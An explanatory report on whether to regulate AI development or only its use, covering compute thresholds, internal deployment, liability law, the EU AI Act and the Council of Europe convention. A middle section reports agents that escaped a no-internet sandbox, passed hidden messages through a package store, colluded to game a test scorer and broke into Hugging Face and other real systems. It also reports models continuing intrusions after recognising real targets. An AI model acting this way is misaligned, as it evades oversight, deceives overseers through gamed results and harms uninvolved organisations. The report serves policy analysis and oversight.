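# Governing the development of advanced AI, as distinct from its use: international proposals and obstacles

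## What is the difference between governing AI development and governing AI use?

AI governance is the body of laws, treaties, standards and company policies that constrain how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some of these rules apply to the use of finished systems, such as rules against letting software fire employees or cloning a voice to commit fraud. Others apply earlier, inside the companies that build AI, and govern whether and how they develop more capable systems.

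Development is the work of creating a more capable AI system, including research, training, further training and testing, until outsiders get access to it. Use is what a person, company or state does with a system that already exists. People often confuse the two in public debate, and Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, objects that calls for comprehensive regulation "conflate two distinct regulatory objects". The distinction matters in practice because a rule aimed at one can leave the other unchanged. A government that outlawed every harmful application it could think of would still have no control over what a laboratory trains next year, and the models already on sale would keep working even if it stopped all training tomorrow.

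### One model, from chips to customers

The life of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, begins with chips. The developer buys specialised processors, or rents them from a cloud company, to supply compute, which means both the computing work that AI needs and the hardware that does it. Training compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model belongs to its most heavily regulated class, models "with systemic risk", when its training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take more than 300 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips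 running at full speed would take under twelve days. A rule at this stage can govern who may buy the chips, where sellers may ship them, and who must report owning a large cluster.

Researchers also look for better designs and training methods. This work is hard to regulate because it consists mostly of ideas, code and short experiments on modest hardware. A government could still forbid a line of research, or require a laboratory to guard its discoveries. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a developer that lets a foreign adversary steal a powerful algorithmic secret, a danger that rules about the properties of models would not address.

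An AI model is a network of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The trained weights are the product, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The largest part of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey advised by experts nominated by more than 30 countries. A rule could cap the run, require a licence for it, or only require notice, as the EU does. Because developers must plan their compute in advance, the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large run starts and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the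 estimate passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

In post-training, which follows pre-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more compute when the model runs. A training rule that covered only pre-training would therefore miss many of these gains.

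The developer's own staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, then test the model. A rule could prescribe the tests and specify which results bar the model from going further. The benefit of such a rule is less certain than it once seemed, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so the tests could miss dangerous capabilities.

Developers may use their own AI systems before releasing them, which is called internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how the internal version can differ from the one sold to customers. It may not be trained to refuse harmful requests, and it may be able to change experimental code or launch training runs. Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the world's most advanced systems to be used inside the companies that build them before they are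 used anywhere else. A regulator could limit the system's permissions, require logs, or ask for regular reports.

Release makes the model available to people outside the developer, usually as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, content filters and web access. The developer can keep the weights private and sell access to the model, or publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. The natural way to regulate this stage is to set conditions on release, such as requiring certain tests before sale or prohibiting developers from publishing the weights of models above some level of danger.

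After a model is released, customers use it, as does anyone who has stolen an account. Running the model to get an output is called inference. Rules at this stage govern conduct, such as what a doctor may delegate to the system or which requests the supplier must block. The stages are closer to a loop than a line, because developers also collect feedback and continue training the model after release.

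### The same worry, regulated at either end

California and Texas offer good examples of rules on AI use. The California State Senate reports that the state's legislature passed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, in 2026, by 28 votes to 10 in the Senate and 53 to 14 in the Assembly. The bill would bar employers from relying on an AI system alone to fire or discipline workers, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*. If the system was the main evaluator, a human would have to review and corroborate the decision, and workers could ask to see the data behind it.

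A cap on training runs, such as a ban on any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, would bind a handful of laboratories, whereas the California bill binds a great many employers. A worker who loses her job can complain, but a training run has no obvious victim, so an inspector would have to find it by looking at chips, power or company records. A court can reinstate the worker but can't easily undo a training run, because by then the weights exist and a copy works as well as the original. The two rules also hardly overlap in what they prevent. The cap does nothing for someone whose employer uses old software to fire people, and the employment bill applies regardless of how much compute the software took to train.

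Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until mid-March 2025, would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to services such as healthcare. A hospital company that let software decide which patients to see first would have had to prepare these documents. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat the bill as the leading American example of regulation by use, although it covered developers and distributors as well as users. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The hospital would have assessed software for a known task affecting patients, whereas the developer assesses a system that may have no customers yet.

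Rules on AI development range from reporting duties to bans, and an argument against a ban isn't necessarily an argument against a reporting duty. The quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires, for example, don't stop anyone from training a model.

### Developers, deployers, models and applications

People often distinguish governing development from governing use by whom a rule binds. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, use "developer" for a company that builds a general-purpose model and "deployer" for one that applies it to a particular purpose. But a company in one role can also do the work of the other. For example, a developer is using AI when its engineers write code with their own unreleased model, and a hospital that retrains a purchased model on its own scans is a deployer doing a little development. A law that orders developers to block certain customer requests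 regulates use, even though it binds developers.

It also doesn't help much to ask whether a rule concerns models or applications, the products that people build around models for particular tasks, because rules about models sometimes only partly govern development. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, for example, applies partly to sales and partly to training. Its definition of these models excludes those in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which ties the chapter to sales. But the European Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, and expects the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk throughout the lifecycle.

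Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the companies that develop advanced AI, rather than their models or how those models are used. For example, a rule might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI. Such a rule could apply across a company's activities, including those that don't concern a particular model, such as vetting staff.

### Cases near the line

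Fine-tuning an open-weight model is further training, so it counts as development no matter who does it. But a rule covering every small adjustment would impose obligations meant for frontier laboratories on ordinary businesses. The European Commission's *General FAQ* avoids this by setting a threshold. Whoever modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of its provider (the AI Act's word for developer) only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A proposed Californian law instead set its threshold at $10 million spent on fine-tuning.

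Hacker and colleagues object to the money test because some people change a model's risks without spending much, and the objection seems to apply equally to the one-third rule. Removing a model's safeguards, their example of a change that should count, can take far less than a third of the original compute. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from the most advanced ones. This method, distillation, copies ability from a stronger model and can't by itself extend the frontier. Missing such low-compute changes is probably acceptable if a rule is meant only to limit the frontier, but not if it is meant to stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

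An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, that let it pursue a goal over many steps. Suppose a laboratory is testing an unreleased agent, and the agent reaches the live internet and breaks into a stranger's computers. OpenAI's agents did this to the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to an investigation that the evaluation organisation METR published that August. This falls under development because the purpose was testing and no outsider had the system, although to the stranger it looks just like an attack with a finished product. The distinction matters because a regime that begins at release would not apply until after the damage. Laws against computer intrusion may still apply, but they work mainly after the event, and a prosecutor would have to decide whose intention counts.

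A model that does AI research inside its own laboratory is harder to classify, because the company is using one system to develop a better one. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had said by 2025 that its model Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". For governance, it is sensible to count such work as development because it produces new capability, while accepting that it is also internal deployment.

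Laws differ in how they treat AI systems used only inside the company that developed them. A US Senate bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines "deploy" as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a non-compliant system would not apply to one kept inside the company, however much research it did there. SB 53 requires developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but it doesn't define the word. The EU's AI Act provides a stronger basis for covering internal systems. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, reads the Act as covering them once a company puts them into service, with only a narrow exception for systems built and run purely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that speeding up commercial model development shouldn't qualify for that exception. These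 boundaries are untested, though, and the Act still doesn't cover research done before a system is put into service.

Publishing a model's weights is the developer's last act before use begins and the last point at which a rule can bind the developer alone, so in that respect it belongs on the development side. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. After publishing the weights it can do neither, and anyone who receives them can also become a developer by fine-tuning the model. The AI Act partly reflects this. It exempts providers of open-source models from several duties, but the European Commission notes that the exemption ends once a model counts as having systemic risk.

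Chips are a means of both developing and using AI, since the same processors can train a new model or run an old one. A government that restricts chip exports to slow foreign training will also restrict inference, including for hospitals and banks in the buyer's country. The seller may not know the buyer's purpose, and the buyer can change it after delivery. A chip control that aims to limit training therefore belongs among the rules on development, but because it also hinders use, any assessment of it has to consider its effects on both.

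### Why development raises an international question

A state can enforce rules on much AI use on its own, without a treaty or foreign inspectors. If California bans employers from letting software dismiss workers and a neighbouring state allows it, Californian workers are still protected, because the employer, the worker and the court are all in California.

Frontier AI development differs from AI use partly because so few countries do it. Hacker and colleagues count perhaps two to four "developer states", led by the United States and China, and call most others "deployer states". A deployer state can enforce its law against a hospital or employer on its territory. It may also write rules for foreign laboratories, but it will struggle to enforce them when the people responsible and their assets are abroad, especially if it is a small state. The EU partly gets around this by applying its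 duties to any company that puts a general-purpose model on sale in the Union, wherever the company is based. This works on a laboratory that wants European customers, but much less well on one that keeps its strongest model at home for its own research.

An AI model can spread or act beyond the country whose laws allowed it to be built. Published or stolen weights can be copied across borders as a file. An agent with an internet connection can act on computers in any country. Competitors can use distillation to acquire some of a model's abilities from its outputs, even when the weights stay secret. If a laboratory in one country trains a model that can find a way into almost any bank's network, banks everywhere are exposed, whatever their own governments have decided about the use of AI in banking.

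The contrast has limits, since fraud and cyberattacks are uses that cross borders every day, while plenty of development, such as a university training a small translation model, affects nobody abroad. The difference is large at the frontier and for capabilities that can do serious harm at a distance. A government alarmed by what a foreign laboratory is about to train has to deal with the laboratory's host government or its chip suppliers, because regulating its own citizens won't solve the problem.

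## Should rules reach development, or only use?

Many people who want governments to regulate AI think the law should cover how people use AI systems and leave engineers free to build them. If they are right, an international agreement to limit development would restrict the wrong thing, however well designed it was.

### The case for regulating only use

Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), that the law should govern what people do with AI rather than how it is built. He reasons that a murderer is guilty whatever tool he used, and that legislators don't write a separate code for making hammers. In his account, governments treated the internet in much the same way, leaving alone TCP/IP, the protocol by which networked computers exchange data, and holding websites and their users to ordinary law.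 In 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran a similarly titled article, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*.

This account of history is selective, because governments do regulate how companies make or run some things before anyone misuses them. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention medicines, which American regulators assess drug by drug, and nuclear power plants, which need a licence for each site and constant inspection. Governments don't regulate hammers this way because a hammer in a warehouse is harmless. The case for regulating AI development therefore depends largely on whether an unreleased frontier model is harmless too.

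Perault also argues that the law already covers most of the harm. Statutes on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and deceptive trade contain no exception for AI, so they still apply when someone uses a chatbot to break them. He thinks prosecutors may lack technical training and coordination between agencies. He doesn't rule out new laws, but he wants them to address risks supported by evidence and to be worth their cost. His argument seems right for fraud and discrimination, where a rule about training runs would add little.

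The case for regulating only use is less convincing for harms too large to punish afterwards. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was meant to prevent "critical harms", defined as certain outcomes causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A trial after such an event can't undo it, and the offender may be dead or unable to pay. Deterrence also requires a person to deter, so a rule about use makes little sense when the system is blackmailing its user. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a model acquires a tendency to deceive people, it will probably do so during training, and its users will generally have no way to notice. A defender of use-only rules can answer that these dangers are conjectural, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that people dispute whether experiments showing deception in models predict how models will behave outside the laboratory.

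Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, argues that a developer cannot make a general-purpose tool safe. The creator of a model, he writes, can no more ensure that nobody misuses it than the developer of a web browser or a calculator can (quoted in Willison, 2024). A request for help with a product review, for instance, looks much the same whether it comes from a customer or a spammer. Howard would instead regulate applications in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly argues that to certify a model before release, testers would have to foresee every tool and setting it might meet, including tools not yet invented. The commentary therefore recommends continuous evaluation in real conditions. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) likewise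 recommends that regulators look at the whole chain of risk around a use, including safeguards outside the AI system.

These are good reasons not to demand a guarantee from developers. But governments require cars to have working brakes even though carmakers can't prevent every crash. There are some precautions that only the developer can take, such as keeping a system off the internet during a hacking test.

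Perault's remaining worry is that rules on development would leave consumers with a few big suppliers, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers to a complicated set of rules and a startup can't. Howard makes the same argument about liability for model creators. The firm that published Perault's article has a commercial interest in the question because it manages funds that invest in startups, although the article carries a notice that such posts express their authors' views and not the firm's. That interest doesn't refute the argument, and the largest laboratories have the opposite interest, since costly rules keep challengers out. The better reply is that legislators can exempt small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed threshold of $1 billion a year in AI research spending would exempt almost every startup, though one that builds on a large developer's models might still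 pay more for them or wait longer.

Nobody can recall a model after its weights are public, so some opponents of rules on development also argue that rules about models come too late. Tech Policy Press notes that even the licence terms on published models are meaningless against states, militaries and scammers who already operate outside the law. But people who ignore a licence will presumably ignore a rule on use as well, and if release is irreversible, the sensible time to impose conditions is before it. A stronger objection is that another laboratory, perhaps abroad, will publish an equally capable model anyway. This is a serious problem for one country acting alone, but less so if several act together.

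### Risk without customers

The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* argues that use-only rules overlook the speed of AI progress, the possibility of systems that evade control, and misuse that spans many applications. It calls for a central regulator that would impose stricter requirements on more capable models before deployment.

Speed matters most if AI systems do some of the research that produces their successors. A company that uses an unreleased model to develop the next one can raise the risk to everybody before either model has any customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a model whose aims differ from its developer's, and which the developer uses to build new models or monitor the company's computer security. A flaw in that model could then spread to everything the company makes. Laws on use would not apply until the results reached the market.

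One possible reply is that developers will take care without a legal requirement, because no company wants sabotage in its own laboratory. This claim was hard to test until the summer of 2026.

### Two sets of break-ins

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what the agents, many copies of these models working on separate tasks, did. They were supposed to have no internet access and, for the most part, no contact with one another. But they could install software from an internal package store called Artifactory, and they discovered how to leave each other messages in it and make it fetch pages from the internet for them. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the store, and security staff rebuilt it. This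 wiped the messages, though the people in charge didn't know about them. They then restarted the hacking tests.

The main test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these unsolved tasks set up a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Redwood Research and METR found in the transcripts. Between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had already obtained the hidden strings by cheating and wrongly thought the scorer would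 reject them.

The agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet and then exploited previously unknown flaws to run commands on the company's servers. Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

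OpenAI had safeguards that might have prevented this but had not switched them on. It had been monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it was running by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that running a model with the public ChatGPT's instructions and controls could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. No outsider has confirmed these figures, and Greenblatt notes that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from the investigation.

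OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, the earliest in April, its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment it used, had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 stole credentials from one company, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into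 one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their aims match what their developers want. That distinction matters much less to the affected organisations than to engineers. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed the break-ins.

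The incidents count against starting regulation at release, since the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to have outside users. They also count against relying on developers' self-interest. OpenAI had every reason to protect itself, yet from 13 to 19 July the agents also got into its own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

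### Could ordinary law have reached OpenAI?

But Perault's argument rests on conduct, and running a hacking agent with its safeguards off is conduct. A defender of use-only regulation can consistently say that OpenAI should answer for the break-in as anybody else would, and that no special law on AI development is necessary. The security expert Bruce Schneier seems to have had something similar in mind in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), where he asks why prosecutors aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He also asks how the case differs from the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across American computer networks in 1988 and led to its author's conviction.

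The difficulty is intent. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's client alert, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. They think a prosecutor could use a provision on recklessness, since OpenAI had disabled safeguards on a capable model, told it to exploit software and left it a route to the outside. But the provision they quote applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. A prosecutor could fairly easily argue that OpenAI was reckless about the damage, but would find it much harder to argue that anyone there intended to access Hugging Face.

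The precedents don't fully close this gap. Robert Morris deliberately released his worm onto a network, and in another case that Cohen and colleagues cite, Porsche deliberately sent cars a software update that had unintended effects. OpenAI was trying to contain its agents, though it did so badly. A more recent ruling by a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, concerned an agent made by the AI company Perplexity that shopped on Amazon for its users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that the user who set the agent its task had accessed Amazon's computers, and Perplexity had not. This reasoning doesn't clearly apply to OpenAI, even though the developer is the user in an internal test, because Perplexity's users had sent the agent to Amazon, while nobody had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

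Britain may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the country's computer-misuse law dates from 1990 and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence.

Civil law looks more promising, because a negligence claim doesn't require proof that anyone intended the harm. According to an analysis published by Mondaq, negligence fits the facts better because OpenAI chose to disable safety classifiers and run models with offensive abilities in an environment that failed to contain them, and an uninvolved company suffered the harm. The warning signs in May strengthen that argument, since they made the harm easier to foresee.

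Plaintiffs have begun to test such theories. In late September a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). On 16 November California's attorney general also sued, alleging a public nuisance and breaches of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", and its suit could force OpenAI to monitor its systems and secure its test environments (Engadget, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem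 that every major laboratory has found (Khaleej Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*). No court has ruled on California's allegations.

If California wins, it will have used a general law to tell a company how to test unreleased models. That would support Perault's claim that existing law is flexible enough. The ruling would also amount to a rule on AI development, but a judge would have written it for one company after the damage was done.

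The money at stake is small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the complaint's 80 or so incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht raises a different objection to liability: it takes no account of benefits. A developer whose systems have helped millions of people gets no credit for it when one person sues, so liability is a poor way to decide how much risk a society should accept in return for those benefits.

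Liability also depends on somebody finding out what happened. Two of Anthropic's victims learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents of lost control but told investigators that there had been more than 80, most of which may have harmed nobody, as far as outsiders know. The Decoder reports METR's view that a proper inquiry would have to establish which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. The developer holds almost all of that evidence. A coalition of state attorneys general had to demand transparency from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a statement from Pennsylvania's Attorney General, describes the model as one that OpenAI had "released", though OpenAI says it had not released it.

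The incidents therefore refute the idea that regulation can wait for release, but not the more careful view that ordinary law should hold developers to account for what their systems do in testing. Ordinary law would still need to be supplemented by some rules on development, because courts can't act on incidents that nobody reports. A duty to report serious incidents and to contain dangerous tests seems well supported. There is much less evidence for capping training or requiring a licence, because a properly sealed sandbox would probably have prevented all of these break-ins, and the agents did limited harm. Anyone who wants a cap has to argue from what more capable systems might do.

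### Which rules reach further?

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that rules based on AI's use or risk often have "a far broader regulatory scope" than rules about the technology, though they may sound friendlier to markets. He makes the point in one of his 95 theses on AI, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, and gives the EU's AI Act as an example. The scope is broader mainly because AI has far more users than developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, while the users include nearly every employer, school and hospital. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and predicts that rules on use will end in universal surveillance, because somebody has to check what everyone is doing.

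Texas's HB 1709 is good evidence for Hammond's milder claim. Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill as covering any small choice that feeds into an important decision. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan first, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. The same might have applied to an employer who drafted the job description with a chatbot. A court could have rejected such an absurd reading, but a small business could not have been sure that it would.

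Dean Ball, who writes *Hyperdimensional*, agrees that such laws are too broad but thinks Hammond is attacking the wrong target. Ball separates laws on the use of AI from laws on conduct, which forbid fraud or theft regardless of the technology. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools, with exceptions for medicine and safety. At the launch of GPT-4o in 2024, an OpenAI researcher pointed his phone's camera at himself and asked the model to guess how he felt. Ball wonders whether this made ChatGPT unlawful in European schools, even though a teacher may read a pupil's face all day. A law on conduct would not raise this question. A commenter below the article, evidently Hammond, accepts that conduct laws are better than the EU's approach, but adds that they are still broader in scope than oversight of a few laboratories and don't bear on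 the case for singling out those laboratories.

Hammond seems to be right about scope, and "regulate use" shouldn't be considered a light approach when it includes laws like HB 1709. Ball is right that extending existing fraud law to AI creates no new paperwork. Neither count measures the size of the burden. A strict licence might bind only five companies and still burden everybody heavily if it delayed a medical discovery or raised the price of the models that other businesses rely on.

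### Regulating the company

Leicht would aim policy at the entities that build AI and at whoever controls data, compute and models. Ball later proposed, with Ramakrishnan, regulating frontier AI companies on the model of finance, because they think a frontier developer is much more like a bank than a drugmaker. American regulators approve medicines one at a time because a drug takes years to develop and doesn't change after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself because its products change constantly and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

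This approach specifies whom the law covers but leaves open what it requires. Under light rules, a company might have to regularly disclose the dangerous abilities it had found in its systems, including unreleased ones, and the tests it had run. It might also have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in outside auditors before risky decisions. Under the strictest rules, it might face the kind of licensing and constant inspection that nuclear plants do. People who think the risks are slight and people who think they are grave could both accept the framework and still disagree about the duties.

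Another reason not to let a model's dangerous abilities decide whether the law applies is that a developer could escape regulation by not looking for them. A company that is covered regardless has no such reason to avoid testing. With a trigger based on spending, regulators also don't have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one.

The July incident fits this approach fairly well. Many of the failures were in the company: a leaky package store, monitoring that nobody had extended to the tests, and a team whose observations in May never reached the people who needed them. If OpenAI's hundredfold figure is roughly right, the model's behaviour depended heavily on the controls around it. A rule covering the company would also have applied to a model that nobody planned to sell. But such a rule would not have fully solved the problem. California's complaint describes another escape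 on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours.

In Anthropic's case, the faulty test environment belonged to a contractor. A law that applies only to companies spending $1 billion a year on AI research is unlikely to cover a specialist testing firm, so it would have to hold the large developer responsible for its suppliers' mistakes or regulate the suppliers separately.

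Companies might also split their research among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about this, because courts and regulators already look past such arrangements in banking and labour law, and with so few companies at the frontier, it would be obvious.

They worry more about what happens if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, which companies below any sensible spending threshold could build. They think regulating the largest developers would then still be necessary but not enough, and they admit they have no very good answer. Strict controls on who may possess or use capable models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt such controls would work without intensive cooperation between states. They would rather see heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models.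 Governments would still have to decide how to regulate the companies that build those models.

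## Which existing laws and agreements reach AI development?

Most of the laws and agreements that mention AI development apply only when a developer sells or releases a system. A few apply earlier, and these mainly require developers to manage risks and report on them. The European Union, California and New York have not clearly given any official the power to stop a training run because the resulting model might be too dangerous.

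### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI (Council of Europe, 2024). The Framework Convention requires governments to keep "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) gives examples of these activities, from planning and data collection through model building and testing to the system's retirement. Judging by those examples alone, the convention would cover nearly all of AI development.

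Article 3(3) removes most AI development from the convention's scope. It exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work is done in a way that has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". This exception depends on how the developer runs the test, so a dangerous capability isn't enough by itself to trigger it. A laboratory that trains a powerful model in a sealed data centre is therefore outside the convention. A company that tries out unfinished hiring software on real applicants is probably inside it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might also fall under the exception, because OpenAI's agents used credentials belonging to the site's users, and privacy is one of the rights the convention protects.

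Two provisions still apply to research covered by the exemption. Article 13 calls on governments to enable supervised environments for developing and testing AI, and Article 25 has them exchange information about risks, including those that arise in research. The explanatory report adds that systems released after exempt research should in principle comply with the convention, "including in regard to their design and development". A government could therefore object to how a company had built a product once the product was available, but the convention gives it little basis for intervening earlier. The explanatory report is also only a non-binding aid to interpreting the treaty.

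Article 16(4) comes closest to providing for a halt. It requires each government to assess the need for a "moratorium or ban", but only for "certain uses" of AI systems.

The convention has other large gaps. Governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it doesn't cover national defence. For private companies, each government chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose to apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles, through its AI Act, to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems, which doesn't include developing them. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI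 Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect.

The convention is not yet in force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Only the EU, which is not a member, had ratified it by then. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far works mostly as a signal. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, summarises his analysis and notes that a signature still has some legal effect, because a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose. Training a frontier model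 seems unlikely to do that, because the treaty exempts such work.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is in force and goes further, although it begins with similar exemptions. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on systems and models before a company puts them on the market or into service (text from ETO AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). Article 2(6) excludes those that exist for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act's preamble (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) confirms that the Article 2(8) exclusion covers companies developing products as well as scientists. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

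*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics can lose the Act's research exemption through the routine practice of publishing models alongside their papers on platforms such as GitHub. As a result, a university group that posts a small model so that others can check its work may face more legal questions than a company that trains a far larger model and keeps it for internal use.

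The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk extend to their development. Article 51 defines these models and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is one of them, using compute as a rough stand-in for capability. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission. Article 53 requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, and Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 is the most demanding. The developer must test the model adversarially, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of the model, as well as those from its sale or use.

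The EU's AI Act exempts development before sale but also requires developers to manage risks that arise during it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that intends to sell a model in Europe has to manage its risks from the start of the large pre-training run. If the company never sells the model or puts it into service there, the Commission has a much weaker case for applying these duties. The Act's preamble also says that the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this would exempt a model that writes code for the company's next commercial model. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines aren't legally binding, so the EU's courts would make the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

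This approach is hard to apply to the research models involved in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to put them on the market.

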